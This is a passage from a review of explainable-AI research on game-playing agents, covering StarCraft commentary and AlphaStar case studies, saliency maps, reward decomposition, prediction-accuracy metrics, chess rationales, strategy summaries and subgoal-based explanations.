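But two of the ten pairs asked 140 of the 202 questions, and two others asked just one each. A single pair asked 13 of the 21 "why" questions. The percentages mostly describe a few talkative people. Participants may also not have bothered to ask questions their partners couldn't answer, since their partners knew no more than they did. Some remarks were implied questions, as when one participant said it was interesting that the player still hadn't taken the gas at some of his bases.

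When participants did ask "why", they often asked about something larger than a move. About half of these questions followed something unexpected, or the absence of something expected. One participant noticed a large force standing in a corner and asked why the player hadn't sent it. This question concerns a decision point at which the player could have attacked. Some of the "what" questions were also about subtasks, such as "I don't get it, is he expanding?" Penney and colleagues counted twelve questions in which participants sought a general understanding of what was going on.

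*The Shoutcasters, the Game Enthusiasts, and the AI* (Penney, Dodge and colleagues, 2021) regrouped the "what" questions and compared the players' questions with the commentators' answers. In the largest group, at 43%, players asked only what some object or action was. Commentators answered plenty of such questions, but a much larger share of their answers concerned the future (28%, against 8% of the players' questions) and rules and general strategy (17% against 4%). The researchers suspect that audiences value this information because they can't easily get it from anyone less expert. If so, a system that answered only the questions users thought to ask would omit some of the most useful information.

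The pairs also wrote down what they considered key decisions, which the researchers defined as events critically important to the outcome of the game. This definition is broader than that of a decision point, meaning a possible change of subtask, because it includes the fights themselves. The pairs listed 228 key decisions, and 85% involved building or fighting. Eight pairs listed the founding of new bases, and each of them did so at least three times.

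Only one pair noted all eight of the new bases in the recording. In nine cases, the researchers found that something else had distracted the participants, and in eight of those it was units that were fighting or looked as if they might. One pair missed a new base late in the game because they were following a group of soldiers that turned out to be standing around. The number of objects on the map didn't fully explain the misses, since some pairs missed a base founded a minute and a half into the game, when there were only 13 objects to look at.

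The pairs' attention to scouting fell even more. They listed scouting decisions early in the game but almost none once fighting began at about five minutes, although the scouting continued. Penney and colleagues compared this with professional commentary on the same match, in which most of the 18 remarks about scouting came after the fighting began. At around twelve minutes, one commentator switched to a player's view and warned that he could see nothing but darkness. A viewer who stops following the scouts can still describe every battle, but she no longer knows what the player knows, so she can't tell when he is about to change his plan.

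Following everything took a lot of time and effort. One pair needed seven clicks and map movements to find out whether a player was building anything new. The pairs took almost 34 minutes on average to go through the 16-minute recording, and the slowest took more than an hour. Three pairs hurried through by ignoring much of what happened. In interviews afterwards, the most common reason participants gave for looking somewhere was just to keep track of the state of the game (46% of cases). Only three pairs kept the production list open, as the commentators did, even though it would have saved them a lot of searching.

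These figures are good evidence about people's habits and the effort involved, and they suggest that a system should point out quiet but important events, such as a new base built during a battle. They can't show which level of explanation would have helped, because the pairs received no explanations from the supposed AI and nobody scored predictions of what it would do next. The pairs' choice of questions isn't strong evidence either, since people may ask what a unit is because they need to know or because it is the only question they can hope to answer.

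### When the player really was an AI

Later, DeepMind released recordings of AlphaStar, an AI agent that had beaten two professional StarCraft players, TLO and MaNa, by five games to nil each. Penney and colleagues used them to see how experts judged a real AI. They studied live commentary by two commentators from their earlier study, and later reviews by MaNa and one of those commentators, Artosis, when both could pause and rewind. The researchers worked from public videos and couldn't interview anyone, so this part is a small set of case studies.

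The experts easily spotted unusual moves but struggled to see how the moves fitted together. Human players of the same faction as AlphaStar normally build a wall across the entrance to their base, but AlphaStar usually didn't. When it did build one in its third game against MaNa, he was as puzzled as before and complained that he couldn't see any tendencies. DeepMind had used five different network configurations under the name AlphaStar, and Penney and colleagues suggest that this may explain the lack of a pattern. MaNa was trying to build a mental model of one opponent when he may have been facing several. A single summary of "AlphaStar's strategy" could have been true on average but wrong about the agent he was playing.

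AlphaStar was also willing to send its army up narrow ramps. Humans avoid this because they can't see what is waiting at the top, and because one kind of enemy unit can block the ramp and split the army in two. The habit won AlphaStar some games but led to many of its worst mistakes. Artosis concluded that the agent had most trouble with ramps, but that human players may be too cautious about them. "It goes up ramps" would therefore be a correct description of the agent's behaviour, but not enough to decide whether to rely on it, because that depends on which enemy units are waiting at the time.

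In its fifth game against MaNa, AlphaStar tried to take a source of gas inside his base. When he blocked the attempt, it put up a cheap support building there instead. MaNa laughed, and Artosis said the building seemed about as worthless as anything could be. About eight minutes into his review, Artosis decided it had been a worthwhile sacrifice, because it may have distracted MaNa's soldiers from a structure that AlphaStar was using to support its attack. MaNa, who had lost the first four games, had assumed during the game that such strange behaviour must be part of a master plan, but later thought he had misjudged the game badly and should have won it. His account fits the worry that people see more planning in an agent's behaviour than there is, especially if the agent keeps winning.

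The commentators' opinion of another habit, building extra workers, changed over several games. Players generally believe that 16 workers are enough to mine the minerals at one base, and the game's display gives 16 as the target. AlphaStar often had more than 20, and once had 27. At first the commentators thought this was slightly wasteful. After AlphaStar had won ten games, Artosis wondered whether everyone else had been making too few. He later compared incomes in the recordings and found that the extra workers brought in noticeably more.

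He could think of two further reasons for the surplus. The extra workers could be a reserve, so that losing five to a raid wouldn't matter, or AlphaStar could be preparing to send them to its next base once it was ready. When the new base opens, many of the workers should stay where they are if they are a reserve, but they should leave if they are meant for the new base. Both explanations also depend on AlphaStar having a purpose for the workers, which its learned policy may not contain.

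Artosis was aware of this problem and said he didn't want to "just rationalize everything". Penney and colleagues distinguish between asking why this agent made a move and asking why anyone would make it. An expert can answer the second question from knowledge of the game, and may learn a good deal from doing so, but the answer may have nothing to do with what produced this agent's move. Tournament commentary has the same weakness, since commentators infer a player's reasons from the screen. They can usually assume that a human player thinks about the game roughly as they do, but they couldn't assume this about AlphaStar.

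A player can sometimes exploit an agent without understanding it. After losing to AlphaStar five times, MaNa beat it in an exhibition match. He repeatedly threatened it with a single transport ship, and it responded by marching its entire army back and forth across the map. He seems to have found a condition that made the army turn around, and he could trigger it again without needing to know why it worked. By then DeepMind had also made AlphaStar control the game in a more human way, which may have helped him, so the win doesn't show that he had come to understand the agent.

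### Reviewing an agent step by step

Artosis and MaNa each judged AlphaStar in their own way, and two people who do this may reach different verdicts on the same agent only because they looked at different things. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, tried to reduce this problem by adapting a procedure the US Army devised in the mid-1970s to help soldiers learn from training exercises. Fire services and hospitals also use versions of the procedure, and a review of 61 studies found a moderate overall benefit. In those studies, people reviewed human performance, so the benefit may not carry over to reviewing AI.

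The researchers built a simplified game inside StarCraft II and trained an agent to play it in rounds. A facilitator first explains to the person assessing the agent how the review works and what the agent is trying to achieve. They then go through the same loop after every three decisions:

1. The assessor says what she thinks should happen in the next rounds.
2. She watches the rounds and describes what happened.
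3. She says why she thinks it happened and notes anything good, bad or interesting. Only then does she see the agent's own explanation of the latest round.
4. She says whether she would let the AI make these decisions for her, what she would change, and whether she would let it make this category of decisions.

At the end of the session, a questionnaire asks her to look back over the whole.

The order within the third step matters because an assessor who has already committed to a reason can't simply adopt the agent's. The last step also covers two levels, since "these decisions" are the few she has just watched and a "category of decisions" is closer to a subtask. She might be happy with the agent's last three purchases and still not trust it to decide when to defend. In a second study, the researchers shortened this step and asked only what the assessor would change, which removed the distinction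 between levels.

The agent in these studies chose its actions by searching ahead. From the current state of the game, it considered a number of actions, predicted the state each would lead to, and repeated the process from there. This produced a search tree, whose branches represent possible futures. In the second study, some participants saw this tree as an explanation, while others saw only the value the agent gave to each action it was considering. These values resemble the answer that a move "scored highest", from which the viewer of the strategy game learned so little. The researchers made the simpler explanation by cutting away most of the tree. Both explanations came from the same agent, so any difference between the groups couldn't come from how the agent played.

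A search tree has an advantage over Artosis's theories about AlphaStar, because it records part of the process that led to the action. It also contains predictions that people can check. If the tree predicts that a base will survive the next round and the base falls, the assessor has found a specific error. Dodge and colleagues report that participants used the tree to show that some of the agent's predictions were false. Participants also said the procedure helped them to organise their thoughts and think logically about the agent, and encouraged them to consider it from many perspectives.

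Both studies were qualitative, and an assessor who finds a false prediction, such as the agent being too optimistic about its defences, may still be unable to say whether it will expand or scout in the next round. In the first step of the loop, the assessor says what she thinks *should* happen before she watches, which comes close to a prediction test. But if she says the agent should build more soldiers, she may be predicting that it will, or giving her opinion of what a good player would do. The Oregon State group did score users' predictions in another experiment, which compared explanations that highlight parts of the input with explanations that break down the expected reward.

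## Experiments with explanations of single moves and of whole strategies

That experiment used Four Towers, a small strategy game the researchers built to give the agent only four possible actions. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants, and at each decision it attacks one of them. A quadrant can contain enemy tanks, forts that fire back, or towns, and the agent loses points if it attacks a town. With so few actions, it should be easy for an explanation of one move to help people predict the next.

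### Highlighting the input and breaking down the reward

A saliency map is a heat map over the agent's input that shows which parts most affect its decision. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), which reanalyses the experiment, describes how the researchers made these maps. They altered objects in the game, such as enemy tanks, and measured how much the agent's estimates changed. Objects that made a large difference showed up strongly on the map.

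The estimates in question are Q-values. Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Reward decomposition splits this total by type of reward:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

One part of the agent's expected reward might be the points for damaging enemies, and another the points lost to enemy fire. The agent learns each part separately and takes the action whose parts have the highest sum. The user sees a cluster of bars for each action, one bar per type of reward.

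Suppose the agent can attack a large enemy fort or an enemy tank. It expects to gain 60 points from hitting the fort but lose 40 to its guns, for a total of 20. It expects to gain 35 from the tank and lose 5, for a total of 30, so it attacks the tank. The reward bars show that it gave up the larger gain because of the return fire, and a user could apply that to the next fort. A saliency map might mark the fort most strongly, since removing it would change the estimates a lot, but it wouldn't show the user whether the fort attracted or deterred the agent.

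*From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) summarises an experiment in which 124 people tried these explanations. One group saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both and one saw neither. Everyone worked through 14 decisions in a two-hour session. At each decision, they predicted which quadrant the agent would attack, then saw what it did, along with any explanation their group received. At the end, they wrote descriptions of how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored these with a rubric.

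Only the group with both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the group with neither. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) differs in its account of the study, reporting that the reward bars alone also had a significant benefit. For predictions, the reward bars helped more than the saliency maps, but results in every group varied widely from one decision to the next. The researchers found no evidence that any group improved over the 14 decisions.

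Participants predicted each decision before seeing the explanation for it, so they could use only what they had learned from earlier attacks, in which the quadrants held different things. Anyone who relies on an agent is in the same position, because they need to know what it will do next and the explanation is about what it has just done.

Dodge and colleagues suspected that people struggled to form a coherent mental model because the agent had no coherent model of its world, so they next used the agent with the search tree. They also used this agent in their work on After-Action Review for AI. When they compared the full tree with action values alone, the 11 people who saw the tree made 48 statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation, while the 11 who saw only values made 20. However, the tree also gave people far more to comment on.

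### A ranked list of moves

Another way to explain a move is to show the alternatives and how the agent rated them. Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues tested this in *Improving User Mental Models of XAI Systems with an Inclusive Design Approach* (2024), using a version of noughts and crosses in which two AI agents tried to get four in a row on a board of 36 squares. Before each move, the blue agent estimated its chances of winning, losing and drawing for every square. It scored each square as the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, and usually took the square with the highest score.

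None of the 69 participants had taken a course on AI. All of them could see charts of the blue agent's scores, but 35 used a redesigned version with 13 changes. The most important changes were exact percentages for each square and a list of the agent's top five moves with their scores. Participants watched three games, predicted 17 of the blue agent's moves, and wrote about its flaws and behaviour. The agent's creator helped set the marking scheme for these comments, which gave points for correct statements and penalties for wrong ones.

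People who used the redesigned version had 4.6 times the odds of the other group of correctly writing that the agent didn't consider its opponent's moves. One of them said the chosen moves had high chances of winning, but the agent didn't seem to account for what red was doing. People who used the redesigned version were also more likely to notice that the agent picked high-scoring squares, and less likely to wrongly call it random or illogical.

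Saying that Hamid's agent "doesn't consider the opponent's moves" may be imprecise. Koujalgi and colleagues used an agent adapted from the same earlier work, and its network receives the positions of both sides' pieces. If Hamid's agent was built the same way, it had the information about red's pieces but gave too little weight to what red might do with them. A user who understood this could reasonably expect the agent to miss a chance to block.

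Written comments scored an average of 129 with the redesigned version and 109 with the original. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.0489) on a one-tailed test, which assumes in advance that the redesign could only help. A two-tailed test would have given a p-value of about 0.10. The 27 people who mentioned the exact percentages or the top-five list averaged 144, and the eight who mentioned neither averaged 80. This could mean that the new features helped, or that the more attentive participants both noticed them and wrote better comments.

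The redesigned version didn't improve predictions. Their average error was slightly larger (0.126 against 0.113), although this difference wasn't significant either. Hamid and colleagues found a likely reason in how people used the top-five list. When participants made a prediction, the list still showed the agent's options for its previous move. People with the redesigned version picked squares from it more often, which worked only if the situation hadn't changed much.

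In the first game, for example, the agent's next move was to a square outside the old top five. Of the 34 people with the original version, 20 predicted the move correctly, compared with 8 of the 35 who had the list. In the second game, the list seems to have helped by steering people away from a tempting but wrong square, which nine people chose with the original version and three chose with the redesigned one.

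So participants learned that the agent followed its own scores and neglected its opponent, which was true and fairly general, but they couldn't use this to predict its moves better. Hamid and colleagues suggest that the redesign gave people facts about the agent without teaching them how to apply them. To predict a move from the scores, a user would have to estimate the new scores after each change on the board, and a list of old scores doesn't explain how to do that.

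### Giving credit for a near miss

The errors of 0.126 and 0.113 come from a scoring method that gives credit for predictions that are nearly right. Most studies count a prediction as either right or wrong, which works poorly when the agent has many options. In DeepMind's version of StarCraft II, an agent has an average of about 10²⁶ legal actions at each step. Even someone who understands the agent very well will almost never predict the exact action, and so will get the same score as someone who doesn't understand it at all.

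Koujalgi and colleagues had this problem on the 36-square board. They asked 86 people to predict four moves. Only 10 people got the first move exactly right, and only three got each of the next two. About nine in ten got the fourth, an obvious winning move. Because almost everyone got each move wrong or almost everyone got it right, the researchers couldn't detect any difference between explanations. On the second move, however, 62% of people chose a square that the agent ranked among its top four.

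Several proposed measures use the agent's own estimates to judge how wrong a prediction is. Let â be the action the agent took, a the action the user predicted, and V the value the agent gives to an action.

- Loss in value is V(â) − V(a), the difference between the two estimates.
- Loss in rank is the number of places between the two actions in the agent's ranking.
- Graded rank turns places into school grades. On the 36-square board, the agent's top four squares earn an A, the next four a B, and anything below sixteenth place an F.
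- Rank overlap compares the agent's ranking with a ranking made from the votes of a whole group. It runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to agreement near the top.

Measuring a user's error by value rather than by rank can change the result. For the first move on the board, the agent valued its best square at 0.2118 and the next at 0.2009. For the second move, the values were 0.2438 and 0.2011. A user who picked the second-best square would be off by one rank in both cases, but her loss in value would be about four times as large for the second move (0.0427 against 0.0109). Because the top two squares were closer in value for the first move, a wrong guess there is weaker evidence about the user's understanding.

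Standard rank overlap gave too low a score to groups in which everyone voted for the correct square. It compares the top entry of each list, then the top two, the top three and so on, each time dividing the number of shared entries by the depth. A unanimous group's list has only one entry, so its overlap falls to a half, then a third, as the comparison goes deeper. One such group scored only 0.57, while a group that had also cast some votes for the agent's third choice scored 0.65. Koujalgi and colleagues stopped increasing the divisor once the shorter list ran out, which raised the scores to 1 and 0.955.

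These measures all concern moves. To see what happens with subtasks, suppose the agent in the StarCraft-like game sends worker A to found a base in the east, a move it values at 0.30. It values pulling its soldiers back to defend at 0.29, sending worker B to found the same base at 0.26, and sending worker A north to scout at 0.10. Four users each predict one of these moves.

| Predicted move | Exact match | Loss in value | Loss in rank | Right subtask |
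|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A founds the base | Yes | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Soldiers pull back to defend | No | 0.01 | 1 | No |
| Worker B founds the base | No | 0.04 | 2 | Yes |
| Worker A scouts in the north | No | 0.20 | 3 | No |

When predictions are scored by value or rank, the user who predicted a defence did better than the one who named the wrong worker. But if these users had to place their own soldiers, the one who expected a defence would leave the new base unguarded, while the other user's mistake would hardly matter. These scores are most misleading at decision points, because two different subtasks can have almost the same value there. A study of subtasks therefore needs a separate score for whether the user named the right subtask.

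Koujalgi and colleagues suggest that researchers could group similar actions and decide for themselves what counts as similar. In basketball, a two-point jump shot belongs with a three-point jump shot if shots are grouped by appearance, and with a dunk if they are grouped by points. Researchers could also group moves by subtask, but they would first have to establish which subtask each move served. The value-based measures also require an agent that estimates the value of its alternatives, which some agents don't do.

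The new measures made little difference to the results. On the 36-square board, the only new significant effect was that people who saw a particular pair of charts chose worse squares than the other groups on the first prediction. This could easily be chance, since the p-value was 0.042 and there were several predictions to test. In Four Towers, the groups still didn't differ significantly (p = 0.59 for rank and 0.87 for value), so the lack of a clear winner there probably wasn't due to crude scoring.

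### Written reasons for chess moves

An explanation in words can give the purpose of a move, which a heat map or a list of scores can't do directly. Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, tested whether such explanations help people play chess. They used Stockfish, a program that plays far better than most people and evaluates positions using more than 100 factors, such as how many moves a player has available and how exposed the king is.

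Their algorithm breaks down Stockfish's evaluation of the move it recommends into these factors, ranks them by weight, and turns the most important ones into a written reason. It can also warn a player about a poor move. In an extended version, the researchers added whether a move captures a piece, gives check, or leads to checkmate on that move or a later one. The evaluation didn't explicitly contain these three facts, and the researchers gave them more weight than the other factors.

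Sixty people played simplified endgames against Stockfish on three consecutive days. Each day they played three games without help, three with whatever help their group received, and three more without. One group got no help, one saw the best move highlighted, one saw the highlight with a basic written reason, and one saw the highlight with the extended reasons. The researchers measured how often people won the unaided games and how highly Stockfish ranked their moves.

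Only the extended reasons made a significant difference. People who received them did better on both measures than those who had no help, and won more often than those who saw only highlights. The basic reasons didn't significantly improve results over either no help or highlights. This fits the idea that people benefit more from hearing what a move achieves ("this leads to checkmate") than from a description of the position ("this improves mobility"). But the extended reasons didn't do significantly better than the basic ones when the two were compared directly, so the experiment doesn't establish this.

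The most useful reasons also may not faithfully explain Stockfish's choices, because they included facts that the researchers had added when its evaluation had no term for them. Das and Chernova accept this, and distinguish an explanation that shows how a system works from a "rationale" that gives suitable reasons in ordinary language. A rationale is fine for teaching chess, but someone who wanted to know when Stockfish might go wrong would need to know which reasons came from the program.

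The participants were asked to play well, not to predict Stockfish's moves. These tasks are similar here because the best move is usually the one Stockfish would make. They differ more when an agent plays badly or has unusual habits. For example, a user who only knew good play would wrongly expect the noughts-and-crosses agent that neglected its opponent to block.

### Choosing which situations to show

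Whole strategies are difficult to explain for a different reason, which is that an agent can meet far more situations than anyone could look through. To deal with this, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018) proposed strategy summaries in *Agent Strategy Summarization*. A summary would let the user learn what to expect before the agent acts, without having to think of the right questions.

They describe two ways to choose the example situations. One is to use the agent's estimates to find moments when a wrong action would be disastrous or when the agent is unsure what to do. The other is to use people's judgement. For example, researchers could ask several people to program the behaviour they would want in an agent, then look for situations that these people treated differently. A good summary should also avoid near-duplicates and show how common each situation is. If the user has to choose between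 two agents, it should focus on situations in which the agents would act differently.

HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a version of the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm, judges a situation's importance by how far apart the agent's estimated Q-values for the available actions are. At one decision in Four Towers, the four attacks had Q-values of 31, −28, −284 and −313. Choosing the worst attack instead of the best could lose the agent 344 points, so a summary would probably include this decision. "DIV" stands for diversity, because the algorithm adds a situation only if it differs enough from those already in the summary.

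Huber and colleagues tested these summaries on three agents that played Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. After eating a power pill, the player can also eat ghosts for a short time. One agent learned from the normal score, one received rewards only for eating power pills, and one lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost caught it. The researchers therefore knew why the agents' strategies differed.

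The 133 participants in the experiment watched videos built around five situations per agent, chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV or at random from ordinary play. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps over the videos, so the experiment tested each selection method with and without the maps. All participants described each agent's strategy and selected up to three objects that they thought mattered most to it. They then compared the agents in pairs and said which one they would want to play on their behalf.

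People who saw the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries were significantly better at identifying the important objects, with or without saliency maps. They were also more satisfied with the explanations. Without saliency maps, they were significantly better at picking the stronger agent. Adding the maps made no significant difference to any of these results, although there were signs that the maps helped people describe the strategies in words when the situations were well chosen.

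Most participants didn't mention using the saliency maps when they explained their answers. One wrote, "I do not believe that the green highlighting was useful or relevant". Another didn't know whether it was better for an AI to look around the whole board or to concentrate on a small area. The highlighting also moved as the video played, which made it hard to follow. Huber and colleagues point out that highlighting is easier to interpret for a photograph, where it only has to pick out the object that led to the label. With an agent, the user must also work out how the highlighted area affects the agent's longer-term plan.

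The maps did help participants realise that the agents relied on information about Pac-Man's own position, which those without maps often missed. The summaries were better for identifying an agent's goals, such as power pills.

Huber and colleagues also conclude that, in experiments on single-move explanations, the choice of which moves to explain can affect what people learn as much as the explanations do. The 14 decisions in Four Towers were themselves a kind of summary of the agent's behaviour, and every group saw them, including the one without explanations. That may be one reason the explanations added so little.

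The Pac-Man experiment didn't ask participants to predict what an agent would do next. A participant could correctly identify power pills as an agent's goal without knowing when the agent would abandon one to escape a ghost. Huber and colleagues cite two earlier studies that did ask for predictions, using summaries designed to let viewers reconstruct the agent's policy. People predicted better when the method for choosing which situations to show matched the way they generalised from examples. But people generalised differently in different settings, so a designer can't assume that one method will suit everyone.

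### Strategy as a diagram of causes

With a summary, users have to work out the strategy from examples. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) instead draw the strategy as a diagram. Their main example is MicroRTS, a game similar to StarCraft II but much simpler, in which barracks produce several kinds of soldiers. Each point in the diagram stands for the number of units of one type, and an arrow means that a change in one number tends to cause a change in another. For example, an arrow from barracks to light soldiers means that more barracks lead to more light soldiers.

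To find the arrows, the method records many games and fits a statistical model to each pair of numbers. The model estimates how much raising one number would change the other while the rest stay the same, and the method draws an arrow only if the effect is clearly above or below zero. This produces one global diagram of the agent's play across all the games. The same models can produce a local diagram for a single moment, with a number on each arrow showing the strength of the effect at that moment.

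Zhang and colleagues say the diagrams should match the agent's behaviour, but don't claim that they reproduce its internal reasoning. In a small version of MicroRTS, predictions from the local diagrams matched the agent's actions 86% of the time, compared with 80% for a decision tree. In a much simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart, the decision tree did slightly better.

Eight people with long experience of strategy games then tried the system. They first watched a recording, wrote down the causes and effects they noticed, and compared these with the global diagram. Several said the diagram revealed patterns that would normally take a lot of watching to discover. Next, they saw a moment from a game and answered a multiple-choice question about what would happen a few steps later. Each person answered one question with the local diagram and a different one without it. All eight answers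 were correct with the diagram, compared with only four without it.

The result is striking, but the researchers rightly call it exploratory. If each person answered one question in each condition, as the totals suggest, then four people did better with the diagram and nobody did worse. Even if the diagram had no effect, four differences would all favor the same condition one time in eight. The conditions also differed in other ways. People without the diagram could look back at earlier moments and see a score for how much each feature had contributed to the agent's decision, while people with the diagram couldn't look back.

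The test also gives limited evidence for explaining whole strategies, because the correct predictions came from the local diagrams and nobody tested whether the global diagram helped people predict anything. The local diagrams do cover more than a single action. They show how one kind of unit affects another over several steps, which may be why they helped people look a few steps ahead. They weren't always easy to read. One expert thought two arrows between different kinds of soldiers contradicted each other, until the researchers explained that the agent was trading one kind off against the other.

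### What satisfaction ratings can miss

The eight experts also rated the diagrams above 4 out of 5 on most questions. Many studies of explanations rely on ratings like these, and often compare an explanation with none at all. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that this is a poor test, because almost any explanation, even one that contains no information, will make users more satisfied.

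They tried to demonstrate this by teaching people two chess tactics online. Participants solved up to ten practice puzzles with an agent that recommended moves. One group got only the recommendations. Another also got empty explanations, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got useful ones, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves. Everyone then tried up to five puzzles without help, earning higher scores for using fewer moves and less time.

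| Explanation | Average practice score | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful | 0.126 | 0.129 |

People who received useful explanations did significantly better on the test than those who received empty ones. People given empty explanations did well during practice, perhaps because the explanations gave them confidence, but the benefit disappeared once the agent stopped helping. The difference between useful explanations and none wasn't quite significant. The researchers discarded many incomplete or careless attempts, which left 70 people in the test results.

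Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the practice or with the agent, and the group with no explanations was, if anything, slightly more satisfied. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. This experiment therefore leaves their claim that almost any explanation raises satisfaction unconfirmed, although they cite a small earlier study in which empty explanations in a nutrition app raised trust about as much as real ones.

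The experiment does show that ratings can fail to identify the explanations that teach people something. Participants learned more from the useful explanations than from the empty ones, but didn't rate them as significantly more informative. With about 30 people in each group, the study may have been too small to detect a modest difference in ratings. But a researcher with only the ratings would have had no reason to prefer either kind of explanation.

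Ratings aren't always this misleading. In the Pac-Man experiment, the summaries people preferred also helped them more. Das and Chernova found that chess players who received the extended reasons played better and felt they had improved more. But nobody can tell from the ratings alone whether a study is one of these cases. Hamid and colleagues' results suggest that the same caution applies to written descriptions of an agent, which improved in their study while predictions didn't.

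A study testing whether an explanation helps people anticipate an agent should therefore ask them what the agent will do. It should also include a group that receives an empty explanation of similar length, because having something to read may itself change how carefully people watch. Ratings are still worth collecting, since users may ignore an explanation they dislike, and the complaints about the green highlighting helped to show why the saliency maps had so little effect.

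## Experiments with explanations built from goals and subtasks

People who watched Pac-Man clips or read lists of scores had to work out which subtask an agent was pursuing. Several research groups have instead tried building explanations around the subtask, with rescue robots, kitchen agents and systems that give advice.

### Starting with the intent and adding detail

In *Are We On The Same Page?*, Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2020) imagined an office building after an earthquake. A person trapped inside expects to leave through the usual doors and the lift. A rescue robot knows about the damage and plans a different route, which will look odd to her until she knows what has changed.

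In one of their examples, a power cut has locked a door by activating its PIN pad and has also put the lift out of service. The robot can report these changes one at a time, or it can just say that the power is out, which covers both. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama call the broad statement an intent-level explanation and the detailed ones action-level explanations. The robot chooses what to say as follows:

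1. It lists the differences between its own model of the building and the model it assumes the person has.
2. It scores the possible explanations, using values learned from examples of human behaviour, and gives the one with the highest score.
3. It updates its picture of what she knows and works out which route she would now expect.
4. If that route matches its own plan, it stops. Otherwise it returns to the second step.

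The robot therefore starts with a broad statement and adds details only where that isn't enough. However, it simulates the person to judge whether she has understood, and doesn't ask her. If its model of her is wrong, it may stop too early or explain things she already knows.

To test this, the researchers recruited 68 people online and kept 54 responses. Participants played the trapped person and watched animations of the robot. After each explanation, they named the next action in the plan and wrote down the robot's intent. They also said whether the robot was behaving as they expected. The researchers had inserted some random actions so that participants would have something to question.

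They compared their method with two earlier ones that had no hierarchy. One spread its explanations throughout the plan, and the other ordered them so that later points built on earlier ones.

| Method | Accuracy | Average number of explanations | Actions questioned (3 of 36 were random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 94.4% | 4.3 | 3.17 |
| Spread over the plan | 86.6% | 9.3 | 4.71 |
| Progressive order | 77.5% | 9.0 | 7.16 |

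Participants also reported the lowest mental demand and time pressure with the hierarchical method.

It is unclear what "accuracy" means here. The results table labels it "plan accuracy", which sounds like a score for predicting the robot's actions. But in the text, Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama describe the 94.4% as the method matching 51 of 54 human responses, and they treat this as evidence that the method had learned how much detail people prefer. They don't define a match. The other two percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 54, so they must come from different numbers of responses or from some kind of average.

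The number of questioned actions is easier to interpret. People who received hierarchical explanations questioned about as many actions as the researchers had randomised, while the other groups also questioned sensible ones. But the count doesn't distinguish random actions from sensible ones, so someone who questioned three sensible actions and missed all the random ones would score the same as someone who questioned three random ones.

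Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama attribute the better results mainly to the hierarchy, but their method also differed from the others in the order and timing of its explanations. It gave fewer explanations partly because "the power is out" counts as one even though it covers several changes. A cleaner test would give everyone the same facts in the same order and at the same times, and vary only whether the robot grouped them and stopped early.

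The "intent" in this example isn't quite a subtask either, because a power cut is a fact about the building. It explains why the robot avoids the lift but not what the robot will do instead. The experiment is therefore better evidence for grouping related facts than for telling people about an agent's subtasks.

### Naming what an action is for

Das and Chernova's earlier study of written reasons for chess moves gave players advice from a very strong program. *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (Das, Kim and Chernova, 2022) instead tested novices with a system that sometimes gave poor advice and could stop giving it altogether. The novices had to decide each time whether to follow the advice.

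The explanation in this study adds one thing to a recommended action, which is the subgoal it contributes to. If the overall goal G consists of subgoals g₀ to gₙ, and the system recommends action a, the explanation is

E = a + gᵢ(a),

where gᵢ(a) is the subgoal that a serves. In the researchers' example of a car factory, a worker might hear that she should fasten the bolts for the chassis before those for the drivetrain. "Fasten the bolts" alone would be ambiguous, because both jobs include that action.

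A recommendation is optimal if it belongs to the plan that reaches the goal with the lowest total action cost. A novice can't work out whether it does, but she may know that the chassis is already finished. Advice to fasten more bolts for the chassis would then immediately look wrong to her. If the advice didn't state this subgoal, she might assume that the bolts were for the drivetrain and follow it.

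The researchers tested this with 105 people on a restaurant planning task. Some received only recommended actions, some also received the subgoals, and some received causal-link chains, which explain how an action makes later actions possible. People who saw the subgoals spotted and avoided more of the bad recommendations than either other group. They also performed better while they had advice and more reliably after it stopped. In a direct comparison, people strongly preferred the explanations with subgoals.

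The comparison with causal-link chains is more useful than most because the participants who saw those chains also had an explanation to read, so the advantage of the subgoals can't come merely from extra text. Here, connecting a move to the subtask above it, as a subgoal does, helped people more than connecting it to another move, as a causal link does.

Participants learned how to do the task, but Das and colleagues scored people's own actions, not their predictions of the system's next recommendation. Good performance after the advice stopped suggests that people had learned how the task breaks down into subtasks, but it doesn't show that they could have predicted when the system would next give bad advice. The explanation also leaves out why the system chose this subgoal over another, which a worker would need to know to anticipate the switch from chassis to drivetrain.

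### When an agent can take up a subtask, and in what order

One way to fill that gap is to describe each subtask and the conditions under which the agent can carry it out. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021), in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, developed a program that produces such descriptions by observing an agent and giving it test problems. Each description, which they call a capability, consists of a precondition that must hold beforehand and an effect that holds afterwards, in words the user already knows.

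Their example is based on the video game *The Legend of Zelda*. The player's character, Link, has to defeat a monster called Ganon and use a key to leave through a door. The agent's individual moves are keystrokes. One of its capabilities is, roughly, that Link can defeat Ganon if Ganon is alive and next to him. In the researchers' user study, people found such descriptions easier to understand and reason with than the keystrokes.

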